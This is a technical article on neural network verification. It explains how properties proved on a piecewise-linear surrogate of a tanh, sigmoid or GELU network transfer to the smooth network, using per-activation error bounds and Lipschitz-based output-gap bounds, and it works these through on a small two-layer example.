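# Transferring properties proved on a piecewise-linear surrogate to the deployed smooth network

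## The network that is verified and the network that runs

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves statements about every output a trained network can produce on a set of inputs. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers the whole set, even if it is infinite. The most exact proof tools work on piecewise-linear networks. Many trained networks instead contain curved functions such as tanh, so engineers replace each curve with a chain of straight segments and verify the resulting network. The proof then applies to the replacement. Extending it to the original network requires a bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ, and the property must hold for the replacement with a safety margin at least that large.

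### Networks, activations and specifications

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and applies a function of one variable, called the activation, to each result. The input to an activation is called its pre-activation, and a sum together with its activation is called a neuron.

Piecewise-linear activations have graphs made of finitely many straight segments. The most common is ReLU, which returns max(0, z). Hard tanh returns z between −1 and 1, −1 below that range, and 1 above it. Smooth activations have graphs that curve throughout. Examples include tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

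A specification requires every input in a given region to produce an output in a given safe set. For an image classifier, the region might be a small box of pixel values around one photograph, and the safe set might be all outputs in which the right class scores highest. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) expresses other requirements in the same logical language, including fairness (changing only a sensitive attribute never changes the decision) and the equivalence of two networks on a region. Verifiers usually search for an input in the region with an unsafe output, and the specification holds when no such input exists. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem this way.

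A verifier is sound if it proves only true properties, and complete if it can decide every property given enough time. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) extended a ReLU verifier to hard tanh and related activations, with two methods. The exact method is complete, but it splits the set of reachable values wherever an activation changes slope, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The faster method encloses each activation in a single convex shape that is slightly too large, so it remains sound but cannot prove some true properties.

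### Why solvers can decide straight pieces

A ReLU neuron with pre-activation z and output v satisfies either z ≤ 0 and v = 0, or z ≥ 0 and v = z. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calls these cases the phases of the neuron. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, each relation in the network becomes a linear equation or inequality. Adding the linear constraints that describe the input region and the unsafe outputs gives a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n combinations of phases. If the linear program has no solution for any of them, no input in the region produces an unsafe output.

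Solvers avoid checking most of those cases. Ehlers pairs a linear programming solver with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula. The SAT solver picks phases step by step, and when the linear program for a partial choice has no solution, the search skips every completion of that choice. General-purpose satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logic and arithmetic in a similar way.

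Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, turns the choice of phase into a number. If z always lies between l < 0 and u > 0, four inequalities describe the neuron, with a variable b that takes only the values 0 and 1:

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u·b,  v ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

The constraints encode a ReLU with input z and output v using a binary variable b. They force v = 0 and z ≤ 0 when b = 0, and v = z and z ≥ 0 when b = 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) also requires piecewise-linear layers, an input region made of polyhedra, and output properties built from linear ones.

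Activations with more than two pieces need no new methods. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* that any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs. For example, hard tanh equals −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1).

The search is finite and always ends with an answer, but it can take very long. Verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer.

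### What tanh and GELU take away

A tanh neuron cannot be split into finitely many linear cases. The verification question can still be written as a formula, but the formula now contains the exponential function, which makes it harder to guarantee that an algorithm can decide it. Bollig shows that questions about ReLU networks translate into linear real arithmetic, the language of sums, rational multiples, comparisons and logical connectives over the real numbers. An algorithm can decide every sentence of that language, and Tarski proved that this remains true when products of variables are allowed. In the 1950s he asked whether it also holds when the exponential function is added, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes a positive answer as a conjecture.

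Isac and colleagues proved that deciding specifications for networks with activations such as sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to Tarski's problem, so an algorithm for either would give one for the other. GELU adds another difficulty because it includes a normal probability, an integral with no closed form in exponentials. But *Verisig* (2018) proves that specifications are decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

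The obstacle arises when a network's largest output exactly equals the safety limit, because computing that output to more digits never settles whether it touches the limit or slightly exceeds it. According to *Verisig*, relaxing all constraints by a rational tolerance δ makes the question decidable. Bournez and colleagues study a version in which the verifier must determine whether the network maps some input to within δ of the target set or maps every input more than 2δ away from it. If neither is true, either answer is acceptable. This problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU networks, as is exact verification of ReLU networks.

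Some tools, such as CROWN, accept smooth networks directly. They bound each activation from above and below during the analysis, and they are incomplete unless they also split the problem into cases. Schwartz and colleagues note that these bounds can be coarse when the input region is large and the activation is not monotone, such as GELU. The surrogate route keeps the exact search and accounts for the curvature with a margin. However, the exact solver cannot prove that the two networks differ by at most δ, because that claim involves the smooth network, including its exponentials. The bound on the difference has to come from calculus and interval estimates.

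### Three functions

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, which runs on particular hardware and software. They argue that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of establishes facts only about the theoretical network. A piecewise-linear surrogate adds a third function.

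| Symbol | Name | Activations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | smooth network | tanh, sigmoid or GELU, as trained | exact real numbers |
| g | surrogate | piecewise-linear replacements, same weights as f | exact real numbers |
| r | deployed program | whatever the inference code computes | the machine's own |

Verifying the surrogate g proves a theorem about g. That theorem alone establishes nothing about the smooth network f or about r, the implementation that runs, which may read tanh from a lookup table, work in integers, and round after every operation. Even simple properties that hold for f can fail for r. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but does decrease in places when computed in 32-bit floating point.

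### A running example

A network small enough to check by hand will serve throughout:

y = tanh(a1 + a2) − 0.5·tanh(a1 − a2), where a1 = tanh(x1 + x2) and a2 = tanh(x1 − x2).

The network has two inputs, each ranging over [−1, 1], and two layers of two tanh neurons. In the first layer, one neuron receives the sum of the inputs and the other receives their difference, with outputs a1 and a2, respectively. The second layer does the same with a1 and a2. The network's output y is the output of the second layer's first neuron minus half the output of its second neuron. All biases are zero, and the specification is that y is at most 1.2.

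Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, y stays below 1.5, but this bound is too weak to prove the specification. The actual maximum is about 1.134, near x = (1, −0.83). A large output needs a large a2 and a small positive a1. At the corner (1, −1), a2 is 0.964, a1 is zero, and y is 1.119. Moving x2 up to −0.83 lowers a2 by only 0.014 and raises a1 to 0.168, which brings y to its peak. So the specification holds by about 0.066, which leaves little room for approximation error. A fine grid is enough to locate the peak with two inputs, but a grid over hundreds of inputs would be too large to build.

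A surrogate for this network replaces four activations. If each is replaced with hard tanh, which has three linear pieces, an exact solver has to check at most 3^4 = 81 linear cases.

### The transfer rule

Suppose that, for every x in the input region, f(x) and g(x) lie at most δ apart, and every unsafe output u lies farther than δ from g(x). Then f is safe on the whole region. The proof is the triangle inequality:

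‖f(x) − u‖ ≥ ‖g(x) − u‖ − ‖g(x) − f(x)‖ > δ − δ = 0,

so f(x) differs from every unsafe output u. Both distances must use the same norm. In the running example the condition on g becomes g(x) ≤ 1.2 − δ, and safe sets of other shapes need their own version of this subtraction.

Leaving out the margin can produce a false conclusion. For example, the limit could be 1.1 instead, and the surrogate could replace every tanh with the function that returns z between −0.7 and 0.7 and stays flat outside that range. The surrogate's output then never exceeds 0.7 + 0.5·0.7 = 1.05, so it provably respects the limit, but the smooth network reaches 1.134 at x = (1, −0.83). The surrogate gives 0.965 there, so δ is at least 0.169. The margin rule prevents the mistake because it requires the surrogate to stay below about 0.93, and its output at this point is higher.

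A surrogate can also fail where the smooth network is safe. With hard tanh in all four places and the limit back at 1.2, the surrogate reaches 1.5 at (1, −1), where the smooth network gives 1.119. Because the rule works in only one direction, a failed proof about g does not settle whether f meets the specification.

The proof doesn't require g to be piecewise linear or f to be smooth, so the same inequality covers the step from f to r, given a bound on the difference between them. Bournez and colleagues use it in the opposite order. They start from a ReLU network, build a smooth network that approximates it to within δ/4, and show that answers about the smooth network settle the original question, provided the original outputs satisfy the gap condition between δ and 2δ.

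### Why a small average gap is not enough

The rule requires δ to hold at every input in the region, which test data cannot establish. Suppose f and g agree everywhere except on a small patch where they differ by 0.5, and a random test input lands in the patch once in 10,000 times. The average gap is 0.00005. A test set of 1,000 inputs misses the patch with probability 0.9999^1000, about 90%, in which case the measured gap is zero. If g equals 1.1 inside the patch, f may equal 1.6 there, and a proof about g with a margin of 0.00005 would not rule this out. Using the largest gap on the test set instead of the average does not fix the problem, because it is only a lower bound on the largest gap in the region.

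A replacement activation may approximate the original poorly on some inputs because it was fitted only to the range of pre-activations recorded on a dataset, with no check on its behaviour outside that range. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), which studies networks that use polynomial activations so that they can run on encrypted data, reports that proved ranges can be significantly larger than ranges estimated from a dataset. If an input produces a pre-activation inside the proved range but outside the estimated one, the network uses the replacement activation where its accuracy has not been checked.

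### The steps of a transfer

A proof that reaches the deployed program takes five steps, in this order.

1. Bound each neuron's error. For every activation, find an interval that provably contains all its pre-activations, and prove a limit on the difference between the activation and its replacement over that interval.
2. Bound the output gap. Follow the neuron errors through the later layers, where weights and slopes enlarge or shrink them, to obtain a single proved number δ. Schwartz and colleagues arrive at a weighted sum of the neuron errors.
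3. Tighten and verify. Shrink the safe set by δ and run a complete verifier on g.
4. Repair a failure. If the verifier finds an input at which g breaks the tightened specification, evaluate f there. Either f is unsafe too, and the specification is false, or the attempt needs a smaller δ.
5. Account for the deployed code. Bound the difference between f and r and add it to the margin, or deploy the surrogate and bound the difference between g and its own program.

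## Bounding the error of each replaced activation

The neuron error e involves a function of one variable, so calculus alone can bound it once the pre-activation range is known. The analysis proceeds layer by layer because replacing the activations in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

### Finding the pre-activation range

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes with lower and upper limits instead of single numbers. In the running example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. Since tanh is increasing, a1 and a2 lie between −0.964 and 0.964, and their sum and difference lie between −1.928 and 1.928. Schwartz and colleagues obtain their ranges this way.

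These second-layer ranges are wider than necessary because interval arithmetic bounds a1 and a2 separately and then adds the results. For a1 and a2 both to reach 0.964, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x1 = 2. The largest possible value of a1 + a2 is 2·tanh(1) = 1.523, at x = (1, 0).

Linear bounds recover most of the loss. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, encloses each tanh or sigmoid between two lines, chosen according to whether the pre-activation range is above zero, below zero or spans it. Substituting these lines backwards through the network gives a bound in terms of the inputs alone. For example, the line 0.2 + 0.582z lies above tanh(z) on [−2, 2]. Applying it to both first-layer neurons cancels x2 and gives a1 + a2 ≤ 0.4 + 1.164·x1, which is at most 1.564.

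### The error of a chord

The simplest replacement puts its breakpoints, where the straight segments meet, on the curve and joins them with chords. Take a segment from p to q, of width h, let c be the chord, and fix a point z strictly between p and q. Choose the number K so that the function

φ(t) = σ(t) − c(t) − K·(t − p)(t − q)

equals zero at t = z. It also equals zero at p and q, where the chord meets the curve. Between any two zeros of a smooth function its slope vanishes somewhere, so φ′ has at least two zeros and φ″ has at least one, at some point ξ. The chord has no second derivative and the product has second derivative 2, so σ″(ξ) = 2K. Setting φ(z) = 0 then gives

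σ(z) − c(z) = ½·σ″(ξ)·(z − p)(z − q).

The product is largest in size at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. Therefore

e ≤ h²·max|σ″| / 8.

The second derivative of tanh is −2t(1 − t²), where t = tanh(z). Its absolute value reaches a maximum of 4/(3√3), about 0.770, at t = 1/√3. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) writes the sigmoid's second derivative as α(1 − α)(1 − 2α), where α is the sigmoid's value. Its absolute value reaches a maximum of 1/(6√3), about 0.096, where 6α² − 6α + 1 = 0. For GELU, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a maximum second derivative of √(2/π), about 0.80, at z = 0.

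That last figure applies to GELU defined with the exact normal probability. Many programs instead use an approximate formula built from tanh and a cubic, and *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) takes this formula as the definition. A network trained with the approximate formula needs a bound on that formula's second derivative.

In the running example, nine equal segments on [−2, 2] have width 4/9, and the formula gives e ≤ 0.0190. The actual largest error is 0.0173, near z = ±0.88. The bound is proportional to the square of the width, so doubling the number of segments divides it by four, to 0.0048. A range twice as wide needs twice as many segments for the same bound.

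### Optimal breakpoints and shifted segments

Segments of equal width use as many pieces where a curve is nearly straight as where it bends. The magnitude of GELU's second derivative is at most about 0.108 outside [−√2, √2], so segments there can be 2.7 times as wide as those near zero for the same error.

Shifting the segments also reduces the error. Where a curve bends in only one direction, each chord lies entirely on one side of it, so moving the chord towards the curve by half its largest error halves that error. The breakpoints then no longer lie on the curve. *Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations* treats their placement as a free choice, because a better placement tightens the bounds without enlarging the mixed-integer program.

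Warwicker and Rebennack (2026), in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations for Sigmoid, Tanh, Probability Density and Cumulative Distribution*, computed replacements that combine both improvements. They compare the largest errors with those of equally spaced breakpoints:

| Segments | Sigmoid on [−7, 7], equal | Sigmoid, optimal | Tanh on [−4, 4], equal | Tanh, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0568 | 0.0274 | 0.148 | 0.0584 |
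| 5 | 0.0502 | 0.0108 | 0.102 | 0.0228 |
| 9 | 0.0273 | 0.00357 | 0.0673 | 0.00750 |
| 19 | 0.00640 | 0.00085 | 0.0159 | 0.00178 |

With nine segments, the optimal tanh replacement is about nine times as accurate as the equally spaced one. For nine equal segments on [−4, 4], the chord formula bounds the error at 0.076, close to the measured 0.0673. With very few segments, the error does not yet shrink with the square of the segment width. Going from three equal segments to five barely reduces the error of the sigmoid replacement, because the segments are still wide compared with the curve's bends.

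Sasao, Frenzen and Butler (2010), in *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, studied how the number of segments depends on the interval and the permitted error, with arithmetic circuits in mind. A rough answer follows from the chord formula. A shifted segment has an error of about h²·|σ″|/16, so for an error e its width should be about 4·√(e/|σ″|). Counting such segments along the range gives

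N ≈ (1/(4√e)) · ∫ √|σ″(z)| dz.

For tanh on [−4, 4], the integral is about 3.29. The formula predicts errors of 0.0083 for nine segments and 0.0019 for nineteen, close to the values in the table. The formula is an estimate for small errors, so it is useful for planning but not for a proof.

A replacement computed for one interval also works on any smaller interval inside it. Warwicker and Rebennack interpolate a new endpoint on the segment that crosses the new boundary. The largest error cannot increase, though the breakpoints may no longer be optimal. Restricting their nine-segment tanh to [−2, 2] gives the running example an error of about 0.0075 with at most nine segments, compared with 0.019 for equal chords.

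For activations without published tables, Schwartz and colleagues place the breakpoints by dynamic programming, restricting them to points on the curve at grid positions. For each possible end of the first segment, the algorithm takes the larger of that segment's error and the smallest error achievable on the rest of the range with one fewer segment. It then picks the end that minimizes this value. One run gives the smallest grid error for every number of segments up to a limit, which helps when many neurons share a fixed total number of segments.

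### Ranges that hold for the surrogate too

From the second layer on, the surrogate's pre-activations differ from those of f. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation in f, ẑ its pre-activation in the surrogate, and σ̂ the replacement. The difference between the neuron's two outputs is

σ(z) − σ̂(ẑ) = [σ(z) − σ(ẑ)] + [σ(ẑ) − σ̂(ẑ)].

The first bracket is the effect of errors from earlier layers, and the second is the replacement's error at ẑ. If ẑ lies outside the interval on which e holds, nothing limits the second bracket.

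This happens in the running example when hard tanh replaces every tanh. At x = (1, 0), both first-layer neurons receive 1 and hard tanh returns 1 for each, so the next layer receives a sum of 2. In the smooth network that sum never exceeds 1.523, and the looser interval bound of 1.928 is also below the surrogate's 2. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* notes that implementers often estimate ranges on the original network because it is easier.

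Schwartz and colleagues prove that the pre-activations of f stay within a finite range, and they assume in their error analysis that the surrogate's do too. This assumption is harmless with their construction because each chord starts and ends on the curve, so over a given interval the replacement cannot produce a value outside the activation's own range. Interval arithmetic uses only those ranges, so its bounds hold for both networks. This argument fails if the segments are shifted off the curve. It also fails for tighter ranges that depend on how neurons vary together, because the replacement errors can change that relationship.

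*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* computes the range for the next layer by treating every earlier activation as σ(z) + d, where d may be any number between −e and e. The resulting problem contains only the original activations, so existing verifiers for smooth networks can bound the range. The paper applies the method to polynomial replacements, but the proof does not require the replacements to be polynomials.

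The proof is by induction on the layers. Both networks receive the same input, so their first-layer pre-activations are equal. Suppose the computed ranges contain the surrogate's pre-activations up to some layer. At each neuron in that layer, the difference σ̂(ẑ) − σ(ẑ) is then at most e in absolute value, so it is a permitted value of d. The surrogate's computation is therefore a case the verifier covered, and its next pre-activations lie in the computed ranges. Setting every d to zero gives f, so the same ranges also contain f's pre-activations.

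For hard tanh on [−2, 2], the largest error is 1 − tanh(1) = 0.238. Adding two such errors to 1.523 gives exactly 2, the value the surrogate reaches. With nine equal chords and e = 0.019, even interval arithmetic gives second-layer ranges of only ±1.966. These fit inside [−2, 2], so the same replacement can work for all four neurons.

Schwartz and colleagues also include the error variable in the mixed-integer program they solve. The cases covered then include the smooth network f, so any range the solver proves applies directly to f.

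### Beyond the last breakpoint

If the range is sound, no pre-activation falls outside it, so the replacement's shape there makes no difference. Reusing a replacement on a wider interval can increase the error. Warwicker and Rebennack's five-segment approximation of the sigmoid has an error of 0.0108 on [−7, 7], but its last segment is still rising at z = 7, where it equals 1.010. Extended to z = 10, that segment reaches 1.048, giving an error of 0.048, more than four times the tabulated value. Warwicker and Rebennack avoid this by adding a breakpoint on the sigmoid curve at the new endpoint, which keeps the error at 0.0108.

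A range estimated from data can cause the same failure. Suppose every recorded input in the running example has x1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. The first-layer pre-activations then lie in [−1, 1], where five equal chords approximate tanh with an error of at most 0.0154. But x = (1, 1) is also in the input region, and its first pre-activation is 2. Extended to 2, the last chord gives 1.323, while tanh(2) is 0.964. The error of a polynomial replacement can grow much faster outside its range.

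Collecting more data may not help much when a neuron has many inputs. A neuron that adds 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, has a pre-activation range of [−100, 100]. A thousand input vectors drawn uniformly at random will almost certainly all give sums between −25 and 25.

Another option is to choose tails that are accurate on the whole real line. Tanh stays within 0.0007 of 1 beyond z = 4, and the sigmoid stays within about 0.0009 of 1 beyond z = 7. By symmetry, the same bounds hold on the negative side, where tanh approaches −1 and the sigmoid approaches 0. GELU approaches 0 on the left and z on the right. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* proves that its distance from these lines is at most the normal density, which is 0.0044 at z = ±3. Far enough out, that distance only shrinks, so checking it at the last breakpoint bounds the error on the entire tail.

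With such tails, the neuron's error bound holds for every z, even if the assumed range is wrong. However, the tails may increase the error or require more segments. For example, continuing the nine-chord tanh as a constant outside [−2, 2] raises its error from 0.0173 to 0.036. The mixed-integer encoding still needs a proved range for its constants.

### Proving the error between grid points

The largest error measured on a grid is only a lower bound on the true maximum error. In an extreme case, a grid containing only the ten breakpoints of the nine-chord tanh would show zero error, because the chords meet the curve at those points, even though the error between them reaches 0.0173.

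Schwartz and colleagues prove that if neighbouring grid points are Δ apart, the true error is at most the grid error plus a correction of Δ times the sum of the largest slopes of the activation and the replacement. They left this correction out of their experiments, which used 1,000 points per activation, because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand. The correction may not be negligible in other cases, even if the actual discrepancy is tiny, as it may well be. For tanh on [−2, 2], both slopes are at most 1 and Δ is about 0.004, so the correction is 0.008, nearly half of the 0.019 that the chord formula gives without a grid.

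A bound on the second derivative gives a much smaller correction when every breakpoint is also a grid point. If the error peaks inside a segment, its slope there is zero and the nearest grid point is at most Δ/2 away, so the error changes by at most max|σ″|·Δ²/8 between the two. In the same example, the correction is about 0.0000015.

For tanh and sigmoid, a few evaluations per segment give the maximum error without a grid. On a segment of slope m, the error can be largest only at the ends or where the activation's slope also equals m. The slopes match where tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m) for tanh, and where the sigmoid's value α equals (1 ± √(1 − 4m))/2. One segment of the published five-segment sigmoid runs from (−2.887, 0.0420) to (−1.368, 0.1923). Its slope is 0.0990, which the sigmoid matches near z = −2.08. The segment lies 0.0108 above the curve there and 0.0108 below it at the left end, which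 agrees with the table.

A proof should include this check instead of copying the tabulated error. Warwicker and Rebennack round their figures to three significant digits and measure the largest error with DIRECT, a global optimisation algorithm. This search provides good evidence, but it evaluates finitely many points, so it does not by itself rule out a larger error between them.

Interval arithmetic can bound the error even when no formula gives its peaks. Take a small piece [u, v] of a segment with line mz + b and positive slope. Since tanh is increasing, the difference between tanh and the line on this piece lies between tanh(u) − (mv + b) and tanh(v) − (mu + b). If both numbers lie between −e and e, the bound e holds on the piece. Otherwise, the program splits the piece and repeats the check on each part. Proving e = 0.02 for the nine-chord tanh requires pieces about 0.005 wide near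 the largest error. The program must also round lower limits down and upper limits up, because rounding errors could otherwise make it miss a violation.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* uses interval arithmetic to prove that a piecewise polynomial stays within 10⁻¹⁰ of GELU. The proof requires a lot of computation, but only once per activation function, after which the polynomial can replace GELU in other error calculations.

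Paulsen and Wang combine sampling with a proof of this kind. In one example, they seek a line above the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], using samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The line that encloses the least area while staying above all four samples passes through the curve at 0.25 and 1.5, and between those points the curve exceeds the line by up to 0.016. Their tool, LinSyn, estimates the violation with a local optimiser and shifts the line up by that amount plus a small margin. It then uses dReal, a solver based on interval arithmetic and repeated splitting, to prove the bound over the whole interval. If the proof fails, LinSyn raises the line by another 10⁻⁶ and tries again. Finding and proving a pair of lines usually takes less than a hundredth of a second.

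## Bounding the output gap with Lipschitz constants

A neuron error bounds the difference at a single activation. Later weights and activation slopes enlarge or shrink that difference before it reaches the output, and errors from other neurons add to it. The simplest bound on the combined effect uses only the network's weights, the neuron errors and a Lipschitz constant for each activation, which is its steepest slope over the inputs it can receive.

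### One neuron, then one layer

Suppose a neuron receives z in the smooth network and ẑ in the surrogate. Of the two parts of the output difference, the replacement's own error is at most e. By the mean value theorem, the other part, σ(z) − σ(ẑ), equals z − ẑ times the activation's slope at some point between them. If Λ is the largest absolute slope on an interval containing both z and ẑ, then

|σ(z) − σ̂(ẑ)| ≤ e + Λ·|z − ẑ|.

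So the difference at a neuron's output is at most its own error plus Λ times the difference at its input. Over the whole real line, Λ is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, whose slopes are both steepest at zero, and about 1.13 for GELU, whose slope is steepest at z = √2. A sigmoid therefore reduces an input difference to at most a quarter of its size, while GELU can enlarge it slightly.

The same difference can also be split as [σ(z) − σ̂(z)] + [σ̂(z) − σ̂(ẑ)]. The bound on the neuron error then only has to hold at z, the smooth network's pre-activation, and Λ becomes the slope of the steepest segment. This version still works when the surrogate's pre-activations leave the range computed for f, provided the replacement has a bounded slope outside that range. Straight segments meet this condition, unlike most polynomials. With chords, the change doesn't loosen the bound, because a chord's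 slope equals the activation's slope somewhere on its segment. The mixed-integer encoding still needs ranges that hold for the surrogate.

Between activations, a layer computes weighted sums. Both networks use the same weights and constants, so the constants cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other:

z_j − ẑ_j = Σ_k w_jk·(a_k − â_k).

Here a_k and â_k are the outputs of neuron k in the previous layer, and w_jk is the weight from neuron k to neuron j. If only the sizes of the differences are known, the worst case is that all the terms have the same sign. With d_k as a bound on |a_k − â_k|, the sum is off by at most Σ_k |w_jk|·d_k. Combining the two steps gives the recursion

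d_j = e_j + Λ_j · Σ_k |w_jk|·d_k.

Both networks receive the same input, so every d is zero at the input, and each d in the first layer is the neuron's own error. The output of the running example is a weighted sum without an activation, so the last step only multiplies each d by the absolute value of its weight and adds the products.

With e = 0.02 for all four neurons, slightly more than the 0.0190 that the chord formula gives for nine equal segments, the outputs a1 and a2 are each off by at most 0.02. Each second-layer neuron adds or subtracts them, so its input is off by at most 0.04. Since Λ = 1 and the neuron adds its own error of at most 0.02, its output is off by at most 0.06. The network's output is the first of these neurons minus half the second, so the output gap is at most 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09.

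### The output gap as a weighted sum

Keeping the four errors separate shows where the 0.09 comes from. Let e1 and e2 be the errors of the first-layer neurons, and e3 and e4 those of the second layer. The recursion then gives

δ = (e3 + e1 + e2) + 0.5·(e4 + e1 + e2) = 1.5·e1 + 1.5·e2 + e3 + 0.5·e4.

With equal errors this is 4.5e. Schwartz and colleagues prove that, in general, the output gap is at most a weighted sum of the neuron errors. Each error is weighted by its neuron's sensitivity, which is the product of the slopes and absolute network weights along a path from the neuron to the output, summed over all such paths. For example, a1 reaches the output by one path with product 1 and another with product 0.5, so its sensitivity is 1.5.

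Listing the paths is out of the question for larger networks. With ten layers of 100 neurons, a first-layer neuron has 10^18 paths to a single output. But the sensitivities satisfy a recursion of their own, running backwards from the output:

s_k = Σ_j s_j·Λ_j·|w_jk|.

In the last layer, s_k is the absolute weight from neuron k to the output. One backward pass gives every sensitivity and takes about as much computation as evaluating the network once. A network with several outputs needs one pass per output. The sensitivities depend on the replacements only through the ranges used for the slopes. If those ranges are wide enough for every replacement being considered, the same sensitivities apply to all of them.

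The bound is proportional to the neuron errors, so a more accurate replacement for tanh lowers it. Warwicker and Rebennack's nine-segment version, whose segments, unlike chords, need not start or end on the curve, has an error of at most about 0.0075. Using it for all four neurons reduces the running example's gap bound from 0.09 to 0.034. This reduction matters because the smooth network meets its specification by only 0.066.

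The true gap is smaller than the bound. At x = (0.23, −0.23), the surrogate with nine equal chords differs from the smooth network by 0.045. The first neuron receives zero and has no error. The second returns 0.413 instead of 0.430, so the input to each second-layer neuron is off by 0.017, where the bound allowed for 0.04. Their outputs are each off by 0.030, half of what the bound allowed.

### Matrix norms

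A coarser version keeps only one number per layer. Let D_i be the largest difference at any neuron in layer i, e_i the largest neuron error there, and Λ_i the largest slope. Then

D_i ≤ e_i + Λ_i·‖W_i‖·D_(i−1),

where ‖W_i‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron of the layer. The running example again gives 0.09, because the neurons within each layer are alike.

The two versions give different bounds when a neuron has large incoming weights but little influence on the output. Suppose the second neuron of the second layer computed tanh(5a1 − 5a2) and had an output weight of 0.1, still with a neuron error of 0.02. It could be off by 0.22 but would add at most 0.022 to the output error, so the weighted sum would give a bound of 0.082. The version with norms would use 0.22 as the error for both neurons and give 0.242.

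The Euclidean norm can give a tighter bound than either. It measures a layer's differences by the square root of the sum of their squares, and the matching matrix norm is the most by which the weight matrix can stretch any vector. In the running example, the first layer's errors have length √2·0.02 = 0.028. The matrix that forms the sum and the difference stretches every vector by √2, which gives 0.04. Adding the second layer's errors gives 0.068, and the output weights multiply this by at most 1.118, for a gap bound of 0.076. This is smaller than 0.09 because the matrix norm depends on the signs of the weights. A vector that makes the sum of a1 and a2 large makes their difference small, and the Euclidean norm accounts for this within one layer.

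The advantage can be much larger in wide layers. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons and independent random weights of variance 1/100. The absolute weights into a neuron add up to about 8, while the weight matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2. The Euclidean bound starts larger, at 10e, because 100 errors of size e form a vector of that length. After five more tanh layers, it is only about 320e, compared with roughly 33,000e for the bound that uses sums of absolute weights. Trained weights aren't random, so it makes sense to compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

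### Growth with depth

Every layer multiplies the differences it receives, so the bound can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose each layer multiplies them by 5, as a tanh layer does when the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 5. An error in the first of six layers passes through the other five and reaches the output multiplied by 5^5 = 3,125. If every layer contributes the same error e and the output is the last neuron's value, the total is 3,906e, and the first layer accounts for 80% of it.

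Tightening the bound by adding segments takes a lot of computation. A gap bound of 0.05 in this network would require every neuron's error to be below 0.000013. By the chord formula, that means about 870 equal segments per tanh on the range [−5, 5]. A mixed-integer solver would have to choose among those segments at every neuron.

In deep networks, the product of the layers' matrix norms can greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) tested a 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have slope 1 above zero and 0.01 below. The product of its matrix norms was 3.07 × 10^10, while the norm of its derivative at the centre of the input region was 0.0015. The derivative norm is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over the region, but near the centre the network is about 2 × 10^13 times less sensitive to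 its input than the product allows.

### Worst-case slopes and discarded signs

The recursion loses precision in two ways. It assumes every neuron is at its steepest slope, although for most inputs most neurons are on flatter parts of their curves. It also discards the signs of the weights by taking their absolute values. In the running example, if a1 and a2 are both too high by 0.02, their sum is off by 0.04 but their difference is correct. No pair of errors puts both second-layer neurons off by 0.04, but the 0.09 bound assumes that both are. Keeping the signs throughout the network requires analyzing both networks together.

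The slopes are easier to improve, because the pre-activation ranges are already available. For tanh, the steepest slope on a range that excludes zero is at the endpoint nearest zero. If the range contains zero, Λ is 1. In the running example, both second-layer ranges contain zero, so using local slopes does not change the bound over the full input region.

The effect is visible on a smaller region, the box around the network's peak where x1 lies in [0.9, 1] and x2 in [−0.9, −0.7]. There, a1 lies in [0, 0.291] and a2 in [0.922, 0.956], so their sum is at least 0.922 and their difference is at most −0.630. The slope bounds must also cover the surrogate's pre-activations, which can be 0.04 closer to zero, so the steepest slopes are 0.50 at 0.882 and 0.72 at −0.590. The second-layer outputs are therefore off by at most 0.02 + 0.50·0.04 = 0.040 and 0.02 + 0.72·0.04 = 0.049, and the gap bound on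 this box falls from 0.09 to 0.064.

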